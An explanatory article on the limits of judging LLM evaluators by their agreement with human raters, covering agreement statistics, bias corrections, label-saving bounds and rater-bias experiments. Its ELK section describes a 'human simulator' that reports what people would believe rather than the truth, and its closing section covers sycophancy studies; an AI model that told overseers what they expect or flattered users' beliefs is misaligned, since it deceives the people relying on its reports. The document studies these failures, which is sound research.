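# Why agreement with human preferences is a limited test of LLM judges

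## How LLM judges came to be tested by agreement with people

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of other language models. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score or a verdict, usually with a short explanation. Researchers use such judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several draft answers, to label datasets and to train new models. The usual way to check a judge is to have people grade the same answers and count how often their verdicts match the judge's. Critics object that a judge can score well on this test by repeating the raters' mistakes, and that the test is of little use for tasks the raters cannot evaluate.

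LLM judges spread because the older methods were slow or crude. Paying people to read model output takes time and money. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that counting shared words works badly for stories and instructional texts, where two good answers may have few words in common. A language model can judge a text by its meaning and costs far less than a person.

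### Three ways to ask for a verdict

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three formats for LLM judges, which developers can combine. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Their prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its reasoning briefly, and then print a letter for its verdict. In single-answer grading, the judge rates one answer, in their version from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt for the judge to compare each answer with.

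The number of pairwise comparisons rises quickly as models are added. Six models make 15 pairs for every question, and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this, but it can miss small differences between answers, and absolute scores tend to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

Reference solutions matter most in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had the OpenAI model GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. This fell to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution, which GPT-4 had written itself before seeing the answers. The answers it was grading seem to have misled it. In one example, GPT-4 accepted a total of $295 for a bookshop purchase, but it gave the correct total, $280, when the researchers asked it the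 question without the answers.

The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When the researchers showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and treated every other result as a tie.

### Human preference labels before LLM judges

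Researchers were measuring agreement between raters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before they had LLM judges to test. RLHF is best known from the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preference labels, which record which output a person liked better, and train a reward model to predict them. Third, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

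Reward models and LLM judges are similar. A typical reward model produces only a number, while a judge writes its verdict in words, but developers can use either output to train models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes LLM judges as a form of generative reward model. Doubts about the value of human preference labels therefore apply to both.

The teams that built RLHF measured how often their labelers agreed with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose the better of two summaries, so a labeler who picked at random would match another half the time. The labelers agreed with each other on 73% of the comparisons in the main evaluations, and with the researchers equally often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73% agreement among the labelers who produced the training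 data and 77% among a second group who produced none of it. These figures suggest a standard for LLM judges. If two people agree on about three comparisons in four, a judge that agrees with a person that often seems comparable to another human labeler.

### The study that set the standard

Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges by their agreement with people. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as creative writing and coding, and gave each question a follow-up so that every conversation had two turns. Six models answered: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then judged at least 20 questions each, casting about 3,000 votes in total. Raters could skip up to five questions if they lacked confidence, so the study left out some of the comparisons that people felt least able to make. For some questions,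 such as those in mathematics and reasoning, they could look at a reference solution.

The agreement rate in this study is the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| Votes included | Turn | GPT-4 with a human | Human with another human | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | First | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties excluded | Second | 85% | 82% | 50% |
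| Ties counted | First | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties counted | Second | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The best-known result is in the top row, where GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. GPT-4's agreement with people was similar, at 87%, on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The researchers concluded that an LLM judge is a scalable way to approximate human preferences, and suggested that the method could become a new standard for benchmarks.

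The 85% figure covers 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. It excludes those in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Including them lowers agreement to 66%, though agreement between people falls by about as much.

GPT-4's small lead over the human raters also comes partly from how agreement is averaged, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement on that question is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores two thirds. It can beat the human score by siding with the majority, even if it is no more perceptive than any of the raters. The majority vote agreed with individual raters on 90% of non-tied first-turn votes, which the researchers treat as the ceiling.

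Agreement also depended on which models the judge was comparing, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, so the average covered many easy comparisons. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

People also cite another result from the study in favour of LLM judges. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's written judgement. Raters called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. They may well be right, but a fluent argument for the wrong answer could also change people's minds, and the researchers did not independently check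 which verdict was right.

### Correcting for luck: Cohen's kappa

A raw agreement rate can mislead because raters sometimes agree by luck, and they do so more often when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater gave the same mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

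Suppose a judge and a person each mark the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 75 and both reject 15. The judge alone accepts 5, and the person alone accepts another 5. They agree on 90 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Each accepts 80% of the answers. Two raters who did that at random would both accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If each had accepted half the answers, $p_e$ would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

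The same correction, using the guessing rates in the table above, turns GPT-4's 85% into 0.70 and its 66% into 0.49. Agreement still falls after the correction, so the third option making lucky matches rarer explains only part of the drop.

Researchers often label kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed this scale without offering evidence for its cut-offs. Other measures also correct for chance agreement, including Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle many raters and missing ratings. All of these measures, including kappa, still count it as agreement when two raters make the same mistake.

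### How the test became routine

Agreement with people is still the main test of an LLM judge. Gu and colleagues call it the foremost aspect of evaluation, reasoning that researchers introduced LLM judges to replace human annotators. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement with the intended evaluation policy as a central quality criterion and adds that researchers commonly use human annotations to represent that policy. It recommends comparing the judge's agreement with those annotations to the annotators' agreement with each other.

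New benchmarks generally test their judges this way. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six annotators each labelled 30 responses from a set of 90. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts on three scores. The kappas are between 0.77 and 0.84, all within the range among the experts, and the paper treats this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark.

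Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned the human yardstick into a pass mark. They tested 54 models on 1,994 items, each of which three trained annotators had also scored. The task was to compare a system's answer with a known correct answer and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first had to show a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 models did. Correlation alone was not enough for the researchers, because a judge that marks every answer a little too harshly can still correlate almost perfectly with people. Their second step used kappa:

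$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{LLM}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

The human mean, $\mu_{\text{human}}$, is the average kappa between pairs of annotators (0.801), and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is the standard deviation of those kappas. The researchers called a judge human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and 23 models qualified. Three annotators form only three pairs, so $\sigma_{\text{human}}$, which sets the range for passing, is calculated from just three kappas.

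Four more models scored above 1, meaning that they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators usually agreed with each other. Han and colleagues called these models "super-consistent" and said they could not tell from their benchmark whether the models were more reliable than people or were missing distinctions that people rightly drew. Low scores are also ambiguous. GPT-5-chat failed the test with a kappa of 0.720, while the much older Llama 3 70B was super-consistent at 0.811. GPT-5-chat's kappa could be the same whether it was the worse grader, was stricter than the annotators, or was right where they had made mistakes.

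### Predicting preference and measuring quality

Researchers use agreement with people as evidence for two different claims. The first is that the judge can predict what people like. A high agreement rate is direct evidence for this if the raters resemble the people whose preferences matter. The second is that the judge can tell which answer is correct, or better by some standard that does not depend on people's preferences. Agreement is less direct evidence for this claim because the raters' votes can be wrong.

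Zheng and colleagues mostly made the first claim. They described LLM judges as approximating human preferences, which they regarded as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. They acknowledged that their single verdict combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. Their data also show how far the two targets can diverge. Fine-tuning the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 high-quality conversations raised its average grade from GPT-4 from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Their explanation was that a few conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers and that people approximately prefer too.

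Later users have often needed the second claim, because whether a proposed scientific law is valid, or whether an answer matches a known fact, is not a matter of taste. For such cases, Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and consider style only when comparing responses that pass both checks. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" should beat both, however dry the wording. A rater who sincerely prefers a wrong answer for its charm has still judged incorrectly.

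In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the problem using measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with what a test measures. Comparing LLM judges with human ratings is a test of convergent validity, which treats a new measure as sound if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This reasoning fails if the established measure is unsound or if the two measure different things. Chehbouni and colleagues found the second problem in the use of SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers who validated LLM judges on those ratings gave the judges different definitions of fluency and different scales (1 to 3, or 1 to 100), and had them grade summaries singly or in pairs.

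Before LLM judges came into use, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, warned against evaluating a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. Doing well in such an evaluation shows that the model has fitted those people's ratings, but it "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about".

Critics object to agreement as a test of LLM judges for two reasons. First, when raters make mistakes, a judge scores higher by repeating them than by avoiding them. Second, when a task is too hard for the raters to evaluate, their votes carry little information about which output is correct, so agreement with those votes carries little information about the judge.

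## What an agreement score can and cannot show, in theory

Simple arithmetic shows how far these two objections apply. In the simplest case, every answer is either correct or incorrect, and a human rater and a judge each mark it as one or the other. The human's accuracy is $p$, the judge's accuracy is $q$, and their agreement rate is $A$. Researchers who validate a judge in the usual way observe only $A$, but they often want to know $q$.

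### Independent errors

With two possible verdicts, the raters agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to slip on an answer the human got wrong than on any other. Then both are right with probability $pq$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, so

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement, labels 95% accurate | Labels 80% accurate | Labels 50% accurate | Labels 40% accurate |
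|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A perfect judge's agreement score equals the accuracy of the human labels. If 80% of the labels are correct, a perfect judge scores 80%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, provided its errors are independent of the labelers' errors. The table leaves out judges without that independence, such as one that copied every human mistake and so scored 100% while being right 80% of the time.

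The formula rearranges to $A = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$, so each extra point of judge accuracy adds $2p-1$ points of agreement. That is 0.6 of a point when the labels are 80% accurate, but only 0.1 when they are 55% accurate. In the second case, two judges ten points apart in accuracy differ by only one point in agreement, and it would take thousands of labelled answers to detect the difference. When the labels are 50% accurate, they are no better than random, and every judge scores 50%. Below that, better judges score lower. If the labels are 40% accurate, for example, a perfect judge scores 40% while random guessing scores 50%. Raters don't fall below 50% just because they don't know the answer, though; something, such as a confident tone, has to draw them towards the wrong one.

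*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to convert an automatic evaluator's accuracy against machine-made labels into an estimate of its accuracy against human ones. If the two sets of labels match only half the time, the estimate is 50% whatever the evaluator scored.

With three or more possible verdicts, two raters who are both wrong can still disagree, so fewer of their errors count as agreement. If raters who err choose at random among the $k-1$ wrong verdicts, better judges score higher as long as $p$ is above $1/k$. Even after correcting for chance agreement, the judge that copies the labels can outscore a perfect judge. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, and raters err equally often on both, a perfect judge has a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 against labels that are 80% accurate, while the judge that copies the labels has a kappa of 1.

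When $p$ is an average over ordinary and hard answers, the less accurate of two judges can also have the higher agreement score. Suppose that four fifths of the answers in a test are ordinary and the rest are hard. People mark 90% of the ordinary answers and 40% of the hard ones correctly, so their overall accuracy is 80%. Judge X is 90% accurate on both kinds. Judge Y has the same accuracy as people on each kind, and so is also 80% accurate overall. If errors are independent within each group of answers, X agrees with people 74% of the time and Y agrees with them 76% of the time. Y agrees more often, without copying anyone, because it and the human raters are both usually wrong about the hard answers.

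### Shared errors

Independence is a strong assumption, since language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings too. Without it, an agreement rate gives only a range for the judge's accuracy.

Let $c$ be the share of answers on which the judge is right and the human wrong, and $d$ the share on which the human is right and the judge wrong. On all other answers they are both right or both wrong, so the gap between their accuracies, $q-p$, is exactly $c-d$. The two shares add up to the disagreement rate, $1-A$. Neither share can be negative, so their difference cannot be larger than their sum:

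$$|p-q| \le 1-A$$

If a judge agrees with 85% of human labels, and 80% of those labels are correct, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. At 95%, it is right wherever the raters are right, and also on three quarters of the answers they got wrong. At 65%, it repeats every mistake the raters made and adds more of its own. The judge's errors also can't be independent of the raters' errors, because if they were, its agreement with these labels could not exceed 80%. The judge and the raters must both be wrong on at least 5% of the answers.

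Accurate labels narrow the range of accuracies that a judge with a given agreement rate could have. Agreement and accuracy can differ only because of answers that people mislabelled, so $|q-A| \le 1-p$. If the labels are 99% accurate, a judge with an 85% agreement rate is between 84% and 86% accurate, so the usual test works well. If the labels are only 50% accurate, the same agreement rate counts against the judge, which can be at most 65% accurate.

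Researchers need an estimate of $p$ to use these bounds, and agreement among the human raters is a poor guide to $p$. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators tried to tell human writing from machine writing, and higher agreement among them did not go with higher accuracy.

### What more raters add

A common remedy is to collect several labels for each answer and take the majority. If five raters err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

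$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |

By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote of independent raters choosing between two answers is more accurate than a single rater only if each rater is right more than half the time. If each rater is 80% accurate, replacing one rater's label with the majority label of five raises a perfect judge's agreement from 80% to 94% and an 80% accurate judge's from 68% to 77%, so the test separates the two judges better. If each rater is 40% accurate, adding raters makes the majority label less accurate.

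Many tests contain both sorts of item. In the earlier example of ordinary and hard answers, a majority vote of five raters would be right about 99% of the ordinary answers and 32% of the hard ones. Judge X, which is 90% accurate on both, would agree with the pooled labels 79% of the time. Judge Y, which is usually wrong about hard answers, would agree 82% of the time. Pooling therefore widens Y's lead over the better judge from two points to nearly four. A very large panel would be right about every ordinary answer and wrong about every hard one, because pooling removes raters' random errors but strengthens a bias that most of them share.

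Panels of LLM judges have the same weakness: in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Statisticians can estimate raters' accuracy from their votes alone, if they are willing to assume independent errors. Doubling the agreement formula and subtracting one gives

$$2A - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

Three raters form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, in the first-turn results of Zheng and colleagues, with ties excluded, people agreed with each other 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. If every comparison had a correct verdict and people were all equally accurate, then $(2p-1)^2 = 0.62$, and their accuracy $p$ is about 0.89. GPT-4's accuracy $q$ then satisfies $(2q-1) \times 0.787 = 0.70$, so $q$ is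 about 0.94. On these assumptions GPT-4 was the more accurate judge, and the calculation uses no correct answers. The equations have a second solution, in which people are 11% accurate and GPT-4 is 6% accurate, so the method must also assume that raters are usually right.

These are called latent-class models because they treat the correct label as a hidden class. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, their method estimates the hidden labels together with a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often that rater gives each verdict for each true class. The calculation typically starts from majority votes and estimates each rater's error rates as if those votes were correct. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

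The method fails when people and GPT-4 share errors. Suppose they all judge by which answer looks better, the better-looking answer is correct in 80% of comparisons, and their individual mistakes in identifying it are unrelated to whether it is correct. The votes could be exactly the same as before, and so could the estimates of 89% and 94%. But those figures would now be the rates at which people and GPT-4 identified the better-looking answer, and their true accuracies would be about 74% and 77%.

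Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove more generally that if LLM raters' errors can depend on each other in any way, the raters' votes are compatible with any share of correct answers from 0% to 100%. This is because correct and incorrect answers could receive exactly the same pattern of votes, in which case the votes would not help tell them apart. The researchers take dependence seriously because language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods.

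Outside information about a judge's error rates can narrow the possible range for the true share of correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of answers, and separate checks show that it accepts at least 80% of correct answers and rejects at least 80% of incorrect ones. The true share of correct answers is then between 50% and 75%.

### Correcting a judge with some true labels

Separate checks of this sort require some true labels. Researchers who have them can also use them to correct the judge's scores, usually to estimate another model's accuracy from many cheap verdicts by the judge and a few expensive true labels.

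Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Take a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a model is right half the time, the judge accepts 60% of its answers, which flatters it. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 84% of its answers, which is too harsh. The correction reverses the distortion:

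$$\theta = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, $r$ is the share of the model's answers that the judge accepts, $s$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the judge's false positive rate. For the first model, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true accuracy, 0.50.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overscored on the labelled set, so it needs no separate estimates of $s$ and $f$. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method's estimates vary less than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples.

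#### How many true labels a judge can save

Even the best correction may save fewer labels than researchers hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for two-way scores. They assume a random sample of answers with both a true score and the judge's score, plus any number of further answers with only the judge's score. They consider every unbiased method, meaning every method whose estimates are right on average, that uses nothing except these scores. The best possible method makes each true label worth at most

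$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed. A study that would need 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge adds.

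Suppose a model gives correct answers 90% of the time and the judge gives correct verdicts 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. At best, it rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. In that case, $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each true label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would save no labels.

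Without a correction, a judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge would be and on some other questions too. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so the best model comes last. Dorner and colleagues found a milder case when they used the answers of Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU. Llama's answers were 79% accurate, but the resulting ranking was very different from the true one. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points, so two models are certain to be ranked correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart.

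The limit of two applies when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. This is a reasonable assumption for a new frontier model if grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. When grading is much easier, a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of two. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model could reduce it by up to a factor of ten. In experiments with binary scores on MMLU and on Zheng and colleagues' data, the best possible reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

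#### What newer corrections add

Later work has found that savings are often small or absent. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a judge and a model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with Rogan and Gladen's correction to the number needed to grade a random sample by hand. The judge saved labels in six pairings, even though the comparison assumed the best possible mix of calibration examples. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5 correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading by hand. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no judge saved any labels.

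Lee and colleagues likewise found no judge accurate enough on Chatbot Arena data for their corrected estimates to beat estimates from human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference limits the damage from a weak judge by giving it little weight.

Dorner and colleagues' theorem covers unbiased methods that measure the judge's errors from scratch for each model, which leaves some room for other approaches. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's estimated error rates within a plausible range, which adds a small bias but makes the estimates steadier. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. They also show that if researchers knew the judge's error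 rates exactly, extra verdicts would improve the estimate indefinitely.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Qwen 2.5 7B than when they came from Gemma 3 12B. The difference $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Using one calibration for two models can make the better one appear worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value, as happened in Fiedler's case study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's scores only where the calibration data cover the agent under evaluation, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values.

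All these corrections assume that the "true" labels are correct, but in practice the labels often come from people. Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. Choi and colleagues explain that if the annotators are wrong, the judge's estimated error rates describe its agreement with them, not its correctness. Researchers can correct for this too, but only if they know how often the annotators err and can assume that those errors are independent of the judge's. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to human raters. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model under evaluation, the crowd's labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

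### Predicting the rater instead of reporting the truth

The calculations so far treat a judge's errors as fixed, but training changes them, and training on human labels rewards agreement with those labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, explains how this might teach a model to predict human opinion even though its developers want the truth.

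In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. To predict well, it has to keep track of events the camera misses, such as a thief replacing the diamond with a fake. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

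Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" uses the predictor's calculations to work out where the diamond is and reports it. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers throughout training and score equally well. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher. After a theft that the camera misses, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

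An LLM judge trained on human preference labels could likewise learn either to assess answers or to predict what raters will think of them. Testing it on new labels from the same raters would not show which it had learned, because predicting the raters well is enough to pass. Prompting a model to act as a judge does not by itself push it toward predicting raters, but a developer who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement is also selecting for a judge that predicts them well.

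The argument assumes that the model has information the raters lack, and that nothing else in training favours the truthful reporter. Christiano and colleagues also imagine both the AI and the human reasoning with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that a real model would be messier, but doubt that this would make honesty easier to train. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred the facts, and they do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator.

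One reply is to change the training so that it favours the direct translator even when both reporters match the labels. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such ideas in early 2022, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, slightly faster each time. Once the thief is too fast for the camera to catch, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays "stolen". The center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would barely change the predictor's internal state but would describe a very different world, so the direct translator's answers would be the ones that change abruptly. The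 center also offered counterexamples to the other main families of proposals, though some of these required additional pessimistic assumptions about how the model works.

Another reply is to find better labels. Christiano and colleagues agree that the direct translator would have an advantage if the labels recorded what really happened in cases where an observer would be fooled. For example, a person could tamper with the vault in secret and then label the result. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. One that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, but it could still miss a trick that no person would think of.

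## Experiments on the biases of human raters

An LLM judge can learn to copy human mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a consistent preference for confident or flattering answers. Researchers look for these patterns either by varying one feature of an answer and measuring whether people's ratings change, or by searching existing preference data for features that predict which answer people preferred.

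### Factual errors and confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined which faults an overall quality score reflects. They used 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models and the rest taken from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

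The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency (such as a summary that misstates the article) lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, though they were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of texts.

The regression relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, so it can't show the effect of factual errors that they missed. The crowdworkers also had trouble telling the error types apart. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included a text that answered a different request. Crowdworkers scored it below the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though answering the wrong request should not affect either of these. Hosking and colleagues suspect that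 crowdworkers' first impression of a text influences their other marks.

To test the effect of style, the researchers instructed the models to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use technical language or a child's vocabulary. Crowdworkers rated the resulting 1,500 texts without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the models were told to sound unsure.

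| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors about half as often as the researchers did when a text sounded unsure, and about a tenth as often when it sounded assertive. The crowdworkers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

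Hosking and colleagues call their own labels "expert", but they knew what they were testing and concede that the labels are not strictly unbiased. The sample has only about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten texts. The finding that crowdworkers miss most factual errors is better supported, because it holds by a wide margin in four of the five styles.

Another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each text sounded. Their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for ratings of complexity. This may be because better answers sound more confident, but texts written under an instruction to be assertive also scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score.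 They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. Wen and colleagues later tested more directly whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

A model's stated confidence can also affect how sure people feel. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose by about 6 points and their average confidence by 11. When people also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose by about 8 points and confidence by 16.

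### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether people reward sycophancy. A model is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's false belief. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the human choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

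Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

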